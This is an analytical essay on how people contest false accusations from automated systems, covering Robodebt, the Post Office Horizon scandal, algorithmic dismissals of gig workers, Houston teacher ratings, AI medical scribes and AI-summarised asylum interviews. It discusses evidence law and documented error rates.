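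Pozzi also argues that a sympathetic doctor can't put this right by listening with extra care, as Fricker recommends when people are struggling to express something. The doctor doesn't know how the software reached the score either, and could lose her licence if the authorities decide that she prescribes too much. Pozzi concludes that doctors may suffer some epistemic injustice too, since they are held responsible for decisions that they can't properly influence.

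Kathryn's case supports only part of this, because she understood her own experience better than the hospital did. The overdose score doesn't define addiction, so the meaning changes only when somebody reads a high score as a sign of it. A clear label on the doctor's screen might prevent some of that.

Pozzi's account would fit better if a clinic wrote the score into its rules, for example by defining "drug misuse" as any score above 650. A patient who scored 700 but took every tablet as prescribed would then be wrong, by definition, to say that she doesn't misuse drugs. Blood tests and pill counts couldn't help her, because the term would refer only to her score.

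### Epistemic calcification

Institutions can keep such definitions long after the people they apply to have found better ones. Hardalupas (2024), in *Contributory Injustice, Epistemic Calcification, and the Use of AI Systems in Healthcare*, calls this hardening of concepts into a fixed framework *epistemic calcification*. It leads to what the philosopher Kristie Dotson calls contributory injustice, in which a marginalised group has developed the words it needs, but people in authority choose to ignore them and keep using prejudiced concepts.

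Hardalupas gives the example of Long COVID. Patients whose symptoms lasted more than 28 days found that doctors' understanding of the disease did not allow for this. The patients catalogued their own symptoms, wrote a report and named the condition, and medical journals later adopted the name.

AI systems could make this kind of change harder. Developers have to choose the categories in the training data, and they have a commercial reason to sell the same system everywhere. Hospitals are slow to replace old software, and staff may trust its categories too much. Hardalupas also cites Keyes's research on software for diagnosing autism, whose developers tend to assume that autistic people don't understand themselves. An autistic adult who disputed the software's description of her could then seem to confirm it. She would learn from an explanation of the model which behaviours it had counted,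 but she would still have to persuade somebody that those behaviours meant something else.

A true objection can fail when an institution has already fixed what it measures, as an American healthcare algorithm shows. Hospitals used the algorithm to choose patients for extra care, and it measured their needs by predicting what their treatment would cost. Of two equally ill patients, one might see doctors regularly and cost $10,000 next year, while the other has trouble getting appointments and costs $6,000. If the algorithm predicts both figures correctly, the second patient can truthfully say that she is just as ill as the first without contradicting the output. To object effectively, she would have to argue that cost is a bad measure of need.

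Researchers made that argument in 2019. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so a score based on cost rated them the same as white patients who were less sick. Correcting for this would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A new measure that combined health with cost reduced the bias by 84 per cent. Hardalupas emphasises the bias that remained, and argues that letting patients contest individual results is not enough if they can't also contest the concepts behind them.

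That conclusion is persuasive, but changing one measure produced an 84 per cent improvement, which doesn't suggest that the category had become fixed. It may be easier to correct one algorithm than the habits of thousands of doctors. The doctors who didn't recognise Long COVID were also inflexible without AI. Hardalupas would have a strong case for calcification if clinics whose software had no category for a new diagnosis took longer to accept it than other clinics did.

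### How #NotMyDebt helped Robodebt recipients compare their debts

In late 2016, Australians began receiving letters about debts that differed in amount, employer and year. Many were certain they had declared their income correctly, so they hardly needed a new concept to know something was wrong. But someone with a single letter couldn't tell whether the department had made a mistake in her file alone or was making the same mistake with everybody.

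The hashtag #NotMyDebt first trended on Twitter on 26 December, according to researchers who followed the campaign and wrote about it in The Conversation. Lyndsey Jackson, a web developer, started a website of the same name over the long weekend beginning 30 December. SBS's *Meet the regional mums taking on the government's automated debt recovery scheme* reports that many of her volunteers were women from regional Australia, and that she contacted Asher Wolf, the freelance journalist who led the campaign on social media. Power to Persuade's *Governments of Australia, consider this your debt notice* also credits an organiser known only as @NotmydebtS.

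Jackson hoped to collect about 20 stories from people with debts. She got more than 300 in roughly the first month and 1,231 by November 2019, or about one for every 300 people who eventually received refunds. The website also explained in plain language how the government had averaged people's earnings.

A recipient could learn a lot from even a few stories. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the scheme is faulty and a 90 per cent chance that her debt is an isolated mistake. She reads about a stranger whose debt also comes from spreading a year's pay over 26 fortnights. If a faulty scheme is 16 times as likely as isolated mistakes to produce such a story, the chance that the scheme is faulty rises to 64 per cent. A second, independent story raises it to 97 per cent. The stories could reveal a common cause, but they couldn't show what share of all debts were false, because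 people who really owed money had little reason to post.

Jackson told RealKM that she also had to consider "what do I want people to say about these things". She tried out phrases on Twitter and used simpler ones on Facebook, so that people there could pick them up and help each other. She thought that even the ABC, the national broadcaster, lacked the words to explain the technical fault in its first reports, but that by 2019 people were comfortable talking about data matching and the reversed burden of proof. According to The Turing Way, the campaigning organisation GetUp created an automated template for appeals.

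This was unpaid work. Quaresmini and colleagues list "epistemic exploitation" as an epistemic injustice, meaning that marginalised people are overburdened with the work of producing knowledge. The term fits recipients who had to explain the government's own calculations to its officials, but it is a weaker fit for the volunteers who had no debts and chose to help.

### Who coined "robodebt" and what changed

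Sources differ on where the word "robodebt" came from. One article in The Conversation says that activists introduced it in late 2016, while Australian Book Review says only that it had emerged online by early 2017. The Turing Way credits the media. Another article in The Conversation says that Wolf, Jackson, Amy Patterson and anonymous volunteers built the word. None of them identifies who used it first. How the word spread is clearer. About 100 accounts wrote around half of the early tweets, some 10,000 others engaged with them, and #Robodebt gradually overtook #NotMyDebt during 2017.

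Services Australia, which now runs Centrelink, lists four names the government used for the scheme, including "Online Compliance Intervention" and "Check and Update Past Income". Recipients who had letters from different years might not have realised that they were objecting to the same thing. With a single name, they could find each other's stories, and journalists and lawyers could find them too.

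Politicians in the governing coalition disliked the term "robo-debt". In October 2019 Senator Matt O'Sullivan called it a misnomer because staff also issued and reviewed debts, and his colleague Hollie Hughes thought it was making people more anxious, as Crikey (2019) reports. O'Sullivan had a point, since an official averaging with a calculator would have produced the same false debts. But two months later the appeals tribunal was sending applicants text messages about their "robodebt matter", because it expected them to understand the word. A Senate committee used the word in the full title of its report, Parliament of Australia's *Accountability and justice* (2022), and it then became part of the name of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

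Press coverage changed too. Scimex's *From 'cheats' to 'victims'* describes a study of 42 news articles, which found that reporters mostly portrayed recipients as cheats in 2016 and as victims in 2023. By 2023 the government had conceded in court and a public inquiry had heard the evidence, so the study can't show how much of the change the campaign caused.

The campaign had less effect on the department. Victoria Legal Aid had also raised concerns early. It said its advocacy with government and in the media brought no changes that addressed them, so it turned to litigation. One recipient, Ms Gay, had her debt reduced to A$6,683 after a manual reassessment, then to zero when she disputed that figure too. According to The New Daily (2023), she told the inquiry that officials admitted the mistake only "because of the groundswell of victims". She may be right about their motives, but the department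 kept averaging incomes for almost three years after #NotMyDebt began.

The campaign mostly gave recipients a way to compare debts and information that the department could have put in its letters. The ideas of an average, a false debt and a burden of proof were already familiar. "Robodebt" began as the name of one scheme, but Australians now use it for a kind of wrong that could occur in other schemes. This let Monique Ryan make her accusation briefly in 2026, when she asked whether the government was introducing "robo aged care".

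## Workers accused by an employer's system, and courts that presume it works

Robodebt recipients began comparing their debts within weeks, but Britain's sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran post office branches, took years to find one another. Many said the Post Office's helpline staff had told them nobody else had their problem. From 1999 the Post Office moved its branch accounts onto Horizon, Fujitsu accounting software that used no AI. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office demanded it from the sub-postmaster. It had its own investigators and lawyers and brought most of the resulting prosecutions itself.

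### How Horizon created shortfalls

Horizon recorded every sale, payment and delivery of cash, and used these records to calculate how much cash the branch should hold. The sub-postmaster then counted the money and entered the total.

shortfall = cash Horizon expected − cash counted

Theft would cause a shortfall, but so would giving a customer too much change, or a software fault that made Horizon overstate how much cash there should be.

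In 2015 a sub-postmaster recorded a delivery of £8,000 to a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland. When the screen seemed to stick, she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. Its records then showed £32,000, so she appeared to have lost £24,000. Fujitsu looked back over five years and found 112 such duplicates. Most had already been corrected, but only because somebody had noticed them. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists this fault among many others, with the years in which each affected branches.

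Sub-postmasters had no button for disputing a shortfall. To start the next accounting period, they had to pay it or accept it as a debt, and the Post Office could then treat their acceptance as an admission. Some recorded cash they didn't have so that they could open the next morning, which is false accounting even if the shortfall wasn't real.

Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, rang the helpline about a shortfall of about £2,000. She followed the instructions, and the shortfall doubled. The Post Office eventually charged her with stealing £36,000, although its own investigator had written that he could find no evidence of theft. She pleaded guilty to false accounting so that the Post Office would drop the theft charge. It also required her to repay the money and not to blame Horizon, its accounting software. Her conviction then looked like another case in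 which the software had correctly recorded a dishonest sub-postmaster's shortfall.

### What the Post Office and Fujitsu knew

In 2010, staff from the Post Office and Fujitsu, which supplied its Horizon accounting software, met to discuss a fault that had made the accounts of about 60 branches differ from the Post Office's own records. They warned in their notes that news of the fault could damage confidence in Horizon, affect current court cases and help branches to blame the software for future losses. Within weeks, Seema Misra went on trial in Surrey for stealing £74,000. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for information about Horizon's faults, but they did not get these notes. The jury convicted her, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

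Fujitsu's staff could also insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing, so anyone who said that a figure had changed by itself was describing something possible. The Post Office denied for years that this could happen.

Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Yorkshire, rang the helpline 91 times about his shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000, and he could not afford a lawyer. In 2007 a judge held that because Castleton had signed the branch's accounts, he had to prove them wrong. He couldn't, and the order to pay the Post Office's costs of £321,000 bankrupted him. The calls should have counted in his favour, because a thief has less reason than an honest person to keep asking his employer to investigate the missing money.

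### The 2019 judgment and the public inquiry

A group of 555 sub-postmasters, led by Alan Bates, finally had the money and numbers to sue the Post Office. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the first version of Horizon, in use until 2010, was not remotely robust, and that its successor had also contained faults capable of causing false shortfalls. He compared the Post Office's denials to insisting that the earth is flat. *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019), prepared for the Post Office while the judgment was still in draft, records that the Post Office had "lost on virtually every point". The exception was the version of Horizon then in use, which the judge considered relatively robust.

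The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. The public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report in July 2025. About 1,000 people had been wrongly prosecuted, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. At least 59 had contemplated suicide, and Williams found a "real possibility" that 13 people had died by suicide because of what happened to them, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. He also concluded that Post Office bosses should have known the system was faulty, yet the organisation continued to maintain that it was accurate. Its current chair, Nigel Railton, responded that the "Post Office did not listen to postmasters" (Post Office, 2025). By the time the Post Office replied to the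 inquiry's recommendations, 9,100 people had received more than £1.2 billion, according to its *We apologise unreservedly*.

Five more volumes will cover who decided what, and when. Williams wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (July 2026) that they were still "some months away", partly because he must first warn the people he intends to criticise and consider their replies. The benefits department also prosecuted postmasters, and the government promised a review of those cases in February 2025. In a motion tabled on 26 November, *Prosecutions of postmasters review* (UK Parliament, 2026), MPs complained that the government had still not appointed a reviewer.

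Post Office investigators seem to have rejected the claim that Horizon was wrong whoever made it, which is the content-based failure in Hulstijn and colleagues' scheme. Prejudice doesn't obviously explain why they disbelieved so many people, because sub-postmasters were often well-known figures in their villages with no criminal record, and the Post Office had chosen them to handle its money. There was also racism. A guide for Post Office investigators, which became public in 2023, sorted suspects into racial categories using offensive colonial-era terms. The guide is good evidence about the investigation team's culture, but it doesn't show whether investigators believed white sub-postmasters more often. The 2010 notes suggest a simpler motive, because admitting that the objectors might be right would have meant reopening old cases.

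### Why English courts presume that computers work

Until 1999, anyone who wanted to use a computer record as evidence in an English criminal court had to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, and that it had been working properly or that any fault had not affected the record. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 set these conditions, which Baroness Chakrabarti summarised in the House of Lords in February 2026 (Hansard, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

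In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, provisionally proposed that Parliament repeal section 69 without replacing it (Christie, 2023, *The Law Commission and section 69*). It thought the section's test was becoming unworkable as systems grew more complex, and that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by someone entering wrong data. Its final report in 1997 relied on an older common-law rule that courts presume mechanical instruments were in order at the relevant time unless there is evidence to the contrary. Parliament repealed section 69 two years later, just as Horizon was reaching the branches.

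In principle, the accused only has to point to some evidence that the computer might have been faulty, and the prosecution must then prove that it was working. But the evidence Misra needed was in Fujitsu's records. Computer Weekly reports the barrister Paul Marshall's view that defendants had to explain Horizon's problems to a jury when they could point only to the shortfalls themselves. A jury that presumes the software works will take a shortfall as evidence of theft.

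The presumption also suits a clock better than a large program. A broken clock usually shows the wrong time to everyone who looks at it, but software can handle millions of transactions correctly and fail only when a clerk presses a key twice while the screen is frozen. A witness's testimony that the software seemed fine that day is therefore weak evidence that it handled the disputed transaction correctly.

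Even a correct statement about general reliability can mislead a court. Suppose, with invented figures, that 12,000 branches produce 144,000 monthly accounts a year and that a fault creates a large false shortfall in one account in 10,000. The employer can truthfully say that 99.99 per cent of accounts are free of the fault. But about 14 honest people a year will face a false shortfall. If 30 others steal from their branches, then 14 of the 44 suspects, or 32 per cent, are innocent. Now suppose that 80 per cent of the honest ones and 20 per cent of the thieves report the shortfall themselves. Among those who report it, the share who are innocent is

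(14 × 0.8) ÷ (14 × 0.8 + 30 × 0.2) = 65%

No court could properly convict any of these people on the shortfall alone, even though the software almost never fails.

### How much the presumption was to blame

Nick Wallis, a journalist who has covered the scandal for years, writes in *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* on his Post Office Scandal website that, as far as he knows, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a sub-postmaster's case. Castleton lost because of a rule about signed accounts. Andrew Green argues in The Justice Gap that people have misrepresented the rules on computer evidence in a way that intimidates defendants. He puts more weight on secrecy, because Post Office lawyers had argued in closed hearings that disclosing material about Horizon would not be in the public interest.

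Green's point is strong. If the Post Office had disclosed what it knew, Misra would have had evidence to the contrary and the presumption would no longer have applied. Restoring section 69 might not have saved her either. For years after Parliament repealed the section, Fujitsu's witnesses kept stating that the computer had been operating properly, in words that closely followed it. Prosecutors can easily meet a test that a standard paragraph from the supplier satisfies. Still, a court can apply a presumption without naming it, and this one gave judges little reason to ask what evidence supported the paragraph.

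Marshall and eight colleagues, including computer scientists and lawyers, addressed this in proposals they sent to the Ministry of Justice in November 2020. IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) introduces the proposals, which have two stages. First, anyone relying on a computer record would disclose the documents that a well-run system produces anyway, such as its list of known faults, security audits and record of software changes. If these revealed a possible problem, or were missing, that party would then have to prove that no fault had affected the computer record.

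The first stage matters most to someone in Misra's position, because she would receive the list of faults before having to say which one had affected her. It would also have taken little work, because Fujitsu already kept a log of Horizon's known errors. When Bates's lawyers asked for the log, the Post Office questioned whether it existed and called it a red herring. It later became some of the most important evidence in the trial.

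### The government's response since 2025

The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked on 21 January whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. One respondent, Mason (2025), argued in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* that the presumption was false. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, thought that both section 69 and the presumption were out of date for AI. A face recognition system can work as designed and still identify the wrong man, so proof that it was working properly would not show that its answer was right. To assess the answer, a court would need the system's error rate for people like him.

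The call closed on 15 April 2025. Ten months later, the government had announced no decision, and Chakrabarti moved an amendment to bring section 69 back. JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing from the law reform charity, supported the amendment. She withdrew it and returned in March with a more flexible version, printed in Hansard. This version would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Hansard records that in the same debate Baroness Kidron asked how a person could make her case "without having proper access to the system from which the evidence emerged". The amendment left this partly to future court rules, and a judge who decided too quickly that no reasonable challenge was possible could still have admitted evidence against the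 accused without establishing that it was reliable.

The minister, Baroness Levitt, preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which judges and lawyers write, and Chakrabarti withdrew the second amendment too. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish in every case that a computer was working, according to its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026). The worry is fair, because phone records, breath tests and till receipts appear in a great many trials. But it applies much more to section 69 than to the March amendment, which required proof only when somebody had reasonable grounds to challenge the evidence. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, had told the Lords that France, Germany and India set stricter tests than England and that their criminal courts still function.

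The committee approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken. The changes were meant to improve compliance with two sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. One covers business records, and the other requires proof that the information a person entered into a machine was accurate. Neither deals with faults in the program, and the second expressly preserves the presumption that a device was properly set. Better compliance could help someone whose colleague typed in the wrong figure, but not someone whose £8,000 the software had counted four times. The next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), made in June, did not change the part on hearsay evidence.

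The Post Office is opposing an appeal against a woman's conviction in a case involving Capture, an earlier program that ran from floppy disks. Lord Beamish told the Lords in March that the woman had died and her elderly husband was waiting for the result. He said the Post Office had claimed to have no information about Capture when he first raised it, but had since found grounds to fight the case.

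### Drivers and couriers whom an app dismisses

Misra had a trial, but a company that finds work for drivers or couriers through an app can end that work by closing their accounts, often without proving anything. To challenge this, a worker has to bring a case herself, and she may not know what the company thinks she did.

Uber dismissed several drivers in Britain and Portugal for fraud after its software had flagged their accounts. The drivers denied wrongdoing and said Uber's messages didn't give them enough detail to answer. Uber replied that specialists in Kraków had reviewed the flags, and in 2021 a Dutch court accepted this. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It held that Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic, and it noted that nobody had heard the drivers' side. Without that, the reviewers were little better placed to catch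 a mistake than someone who checks a debt against the same tax record used to calculate it.

The same court ruled against Ola, another ride-hailing company, which gave drivers a fraud probability score and automatically deducted money for rides it considered invalid. Both companies had to explain the main factors behind their decisions. The rulings applied general data-protection law and dealt with drivers' access to the reasons for those decisions, so the court did not decide whether any driver had committed fraud. Later that year, another Dutch court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to give two of the drivers a proper explanation. A large company may prefer to pay penalties rather than explain its decisions, in which case the driver gets money but still can't clear his name.

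Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire, had to verify his identity by taking selfies in the app, sometimes several times a day. Software compared them with his profile picture. In 2021 the company ended his work, citing "continued mismatches". He had asked for a person to look at the photographs. Britain's equality regulator and his union supported his claim of race discrimination, and the company settled in March 2024 for an undisclosed sum, after his account had been restored. Uber said that its checks included robust human review and that automated face verification was not why he had lost access. The case never reached a full hearing, so no tribunal tested either side's claims.

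Repeated mismatches may be one mistake that happened several times, which would make them weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose a courier takes three selfies a day for 250 days a year. If the software wrongly rejects 0.05 per cent of his photographs, he can expect 0.4 rejections a year and will probably have none. If it wrongly rejects 0.5 per cent of photographs of people with his skin colour, he can expect about four. An official who treats these four as independent pieces of evidence will be almost certain that someone else is using the account. They are closer to a single piece of evidence, because the software has the same trouble recognising him each time. Manjang could have settled the matter by showing his face and his passport to a person, which takes about a minute.

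### Houston teachers and a rating nobody could check

Employees of public bodies in the United States have stronger protection, because the Constitution forbids a state to take away a job that someone has a right to keep without due process. Houston's school district rated teachers with a statistical model called EVAAS, from the software company SAS. In simplified form, a teacher's rating was

average of (each pupil's actual score − the score the model predicted)

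The prediction used results from pupils across the school system. The district aimed to remove most of the teachers whose ratings were poor.

A teacher could look up her pupils' actual scores but could not reproduce the predictions, because SAS treated its method as a trade secret. The teachers' union's expert could not recalculate the ratings either, and the district did not check them. The district had told teachers that it would not correct individual ratings, because this would mean paying to rerun the whole analysis and might change everyone else's results. A teacher could therefore be left with a wrong rating even after convincing her head teacher, the district and SAS that her data contained a mistake.

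In May 2017 Judge Stephen Smith ruled that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their ratings. He rejected their other claims, including one that the method was too irrational to be constitutional. The due process claim is useful for objectors because the teachers had to show only that they had been denied a fair chance to find out whether the ratings were wrong. They did not have to prove that the ratings were wrong, which secrecy had made impossible. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers using such ratings while the ratings remained unverifiable. English sub-postmasters had no similar argument about Horizon, because the presumption let a court rely on figures that the accused could not check.

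### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The company must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and provide a contact trained and authorized to explain it. If the worker asks for a review, the company has two weeks to send a precise, reasoned reply. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the company must correct it within another two weeks or pay compensation, and must change the system if necessary to stop it happening again.

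These rules would have helped the Uber drivers find out which trips were in question. They would have helped Manjang less than they might seem to, because the directive bans companies from identifying a worker by searching a database of faces but allows them to compare a selfie with the same worker's stored picture. A company could also comply with the first rule on paper by having a person approve every mismatch, although the Amsterdam judgment suggests that a court might look at what that person actually did.

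The directive has stronger rules on evidence. Courts must be able to order a company to disclose relevant material it holds, even if it is confidential. If the facts suggest that a company controls and directs someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the company proves otherwise. The English presumption, by contrast, favours the party with the records. However, the directive's presumption covers only employment status, and nothing in the directive makes a company prove that a worker it has dismissed for fraud was guilty. In Seattle, a city ordinance has required delivery apps and similar companies since January 2025 to show that a violation probably happened before they deactivate a worker for it.

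Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Workers depend on those national laws because a directive binds governments and generally does not let one private party sue another. A courier in a country that missed the deadline can ask a judge to read existing law in line with the directive, but if no existing law can be read that way, she has no new right to use against the app. The directive does not help British couriers like Manjang, because the United Kingdom left the EU before it existed.

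## Objecting to text written or judged by a language model

A patient may now have to persuade a doctor that software is wrong about what she said, much as Manjang had to persuade Uber Eats that its software was wrong about his face. Many doctors use an AI scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note with a language model. For *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial scribes the same test consultations. In one, the patient reported inflamed knees and the examination found swelling and redness, but the draft note recorded her as denying both. If she had been a real patient, the next doctor to hear about the swelling might have thought she was changing her story.

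Readers treat a summary of an interview as the interviewee's own earlier testimony, so an interviewee who disputes the summary seems to be contradicting herself. Ruth doesn't face this problem when she disputes her false debt, because the benefits office made that claim and nobody thinks she did.

### From speech to the file

Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, describes AI scribing as a chain in which each stage works only from the previous stage's output. An early mistake can pass through every later stage because those stages have no access to the conversation. The table adds the file and its later readers to Kuhn's stages.

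| Stage | How an error can enter | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | The patient points to where it hurts, or two people talk at once | The doctor or patient, by saying it aloud |
| Transcript | The software gets a word wrong, or attributes the doctor's question to the patient | Anyone with the recording, if it still exists |
| Summary | The model leaves out a detail, reverses a "no" or fills a gap with something plausible | The doctor, before signing |
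| File | The doctor signs without noticing | The patient, if she sees the note |
| Later reader | Another doctor takes the note as the patient's own account | The patient, if the reader mentions it |

Mix-ups between speakers are hard to spot because someone in the room may have said every word in the note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which one draft listed a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's. Kuhn adds that doctors may check a note less closely when it reads as if a doctor wrote it. He also cites research on home health visits in which speech recognition transcribed Black patients less accurately than white patients.

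A scribe can also give an objector better evidence than a doctor's handwritten note would. Some products store the recording, which could show what the patient said about her knees, while others process the sound as it arrives. A recording is less useful in a dispute about tone. In a case before the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario that didn't involve AI, a patient wanted his doctor to delete a statement that he had been "very angry" about waiting. A recording might have captured his words, but people could still disagree about whether "very angry" was fair.

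Without a recording, the later reader has to decide how much a contradiction counts against the patient. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a patient is unreliable. Reliable patients contradict an accurate record of their own words 2 per cent of the time, and unreliable ones 20 per cent. If the doctor assumes that the record is accurate, a contradiction raises the probability that the patient is unreliable to 71 per cent. Now suppose that 10 per cent of records are wrong on the disputed point, and that everyone contradicts a wrong record. The share of patients who contradict the record is then

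reliable patients: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 11.8%

unreliable patients: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 28%

The same contradiction now raises the probability only to 37 per cent. A doctor who doesn't know how often notes are wrong can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

### Error rates in AI-written medical notes

Fox and colleagues used 142 consultations, including recordings with actors as patients and scenarios they wrote themselves, and got 565 notes from the three scribes. AI models searched the notes for errors, and a panel of models tried to refute each suspected error. In 31.3 per cent of the notes, the panel failed to refute at least one. Excluding invented names, sexes and dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's record might have avoided, the figure was 24.8 per cent. One note recorded a definite aspirin allergy when the answer about allergies was inaudible, and the patient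 had chest pain and might have needed aspirin. Two of the scribes described physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone.

These rates depend heavily on how strict the reviewers are. Fox and colleagues told the panel to reject a suspected error if anyone could reasonably defend the note. When they gave a lenient instruction instead, the share of suspected errors that passed review rose from 9.3 to 79 per cent. Depending on the standard, between 28 and 97 per cent of the notes they sampled contained an error. Two clinicians who checked small samples upheld nearly all the confirmed errors, but they also thought all 13 of the rejected ones they saw were real. The headline figure may therefore be too low, unless clinicians tend to accept whatever a reviewer flags.

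Doctors who rated their own notes reported problems about as often, although they used a different standard. In the Davis pilot, 31 volunteers used a scribe for two months in 2024 and rated 356 drafts. They had some concern about 32 per cent of them. They found omissions in 18 per cent and invented content in 11.5 per cent, and judged that 5.3 per cent had an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. Taylor and colleagues also had editing data for 960 notes, of which doctors left 14.9 per cent unedited. If doctors were as likely to leave a dangerous draft unedited as any other, about 0.8 per cent of drafts, or 60 of the 7,545 in the pilot, would have had a serious error and no edits. The true number may be lower, since doctors presumably edit more when they see a mistake.

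Ontario tested AI scribes from 20 government-approved vendors. According to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), scribes from 45 per cent of the vendors fabricated content at least once, and scribes from more than half produced incorrect medical information. These are shares of vendors, so they don't show how often an individual note was wrong. A consultant criticized the tests as several years old (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026), but the C.D. Howe Institute dates the tools to no later than summer 2025. The province's auditor general also found that nothing required users to confirm they had checked a note. The minister responsible replied that doctors make the final decisions (CP24, 2026). Doctors do make the final decisions about prescriptions, but that doesn't ensure that anyone corrects the record.

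People make mistakes in notes too. *One note in three* cites a comparison by a scribe company that found invented content in 31 per cent of its AI notes and 20 per cent of doctors' notes for the same consultations. Human notes also did better in a larger test, described in UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). The Hospitalist reports that the AI notes in that test scored worse in all ten areas of quality, and that the gaps were wider when there was background noise or people wore masks. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a small trial with 18 pairs of notes, AI notes scored slightly higher overall but slightly lower for accuracy.

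### Patients who found false records

*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in 2025 a healthy man in his twenties in London was invited to an eye screening for people with diabetes. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis. The man confirmed that he wasn't diabetic, and they looked through his notes together. He had been to hospital with tonsillitis, but a summary from an AI tool called Annie listed chest pain, probable heart disease and type 2 diabetes. It also gave the hospital's address as "Care Road" in "Health City". An NHS representative blamed human error, saying that a member of staff had spotted the mistake but accidentally saved the uncorrected version.

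This patient could easily dispute the mistake because the nurse already had doubts and the address was absurd. A plausible mistake would have been harder to dispute. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, describes a woman who agreed to AI transcription and later found a false claim of drug use in a medical letter. Such a claim could affect whether doctors believe her denial, as Kathryn's scores seem to have affected whether staff believed her reports of pain.

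Healthwatch England, the official body that represents NHS patients, has collected other mistakes. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes one scribe that confused two drugs with similar names. Another wrote that a doctor had told a patient to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. In Healthwatch England's *AI in NHS care* (2026), a patient complains that a GP never saw information the patient had typed into an online system, and says AI summaries add to the danger.

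Little direct evidence shows doctors siding with a false AI note against a patient who disputes it, and in the London case the nurse sided with the patient. The concern is mainly inferred from the experiments in which doctors followed wrong advice from a model. Some patients already fear it. Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025), in *Cautious optimism*, questioned 20 people in Britain about medical AI and identified epistemic injustice among the harms in their answers. Cases may also be scarce because patients don't read their notes. An NHS worker told Nolan that many elderly or less literate patients might never know there was a problem.

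### Asylum summaries that claimants never see

Asylum claimants in Britain have even less chance to object. Their interview transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. In April 2026 the Home Office, which decides their claims, began using a language model to summarise these transcripts for all its caseworkers. According to Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026), claimants can correct the interview record, but they can't see the summary, and nobody tells them it exists.

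Suppose a woman says that police arrested her twice, and that a cousin bribed a guard to free her the second time. The summary mentions both arrests but leaves out the bribe. An official who wonders why the police let her go may doubt her whole account, although the explanation is on page 31 of the transcript. She doesn't know that the summary left out the bribe, so she can't direct the official to that page.

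The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot of AI summaries in two offices in 2024. Specialists checked every summary before a caseworker could use it and removed 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete. Caseworkers given the remaining summaries took 23 minutes less on average to review a transcript, a saving of 32 per cent, and in later checks their decisions were about as good as those of a comparison group. About six of the 26 users who replied to a survey (23 per cent) were not fully confident in the summaries. The finding on decision quality applies only to summaries that a specialist had approved.

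That screening has not continued in live use. Home Office specialists had checked 203 live summaries by the time Illingworth wrote, and 45 of them failed. In *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, the campaigning organisation Open Rights Group objects that the 203 were only 0.3 per cent of the summaries generated between April and July. The Home Office has not published the total, but Illingworth estimates it from the monthly number of asylum cases and reaches a similar percentage. If the 203 were a random sample, the true failure rate would probably be between 17 and 28 per cent, however small their share of the total. The bigger problem is that caseworkers received nearly all the other summaries without any such check.

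Even that failure rate may miss many omissions. The specialists score a summary on whether it leaves out the most important facts, but it fails only if they find it factually inconsistent or not useful for getting to know the case.

The minister then responsible told Parliament that decision-makers must read all the evidence before they decide a claim (Norris 2026, *Asylum*). Illingworth doubts that this fits with the 23 minutes saved, since that time came from reviewing transcripts. A caseworker who already knows the outline of a story might read it faster without skipping anything, so the saving doesn't prove that anyone broke the rule. But Alsherif and Deen (2026) point out in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that caseworkers don't have to check the summary against the transcript. The pilot version also gave no page references, which made checking slower.

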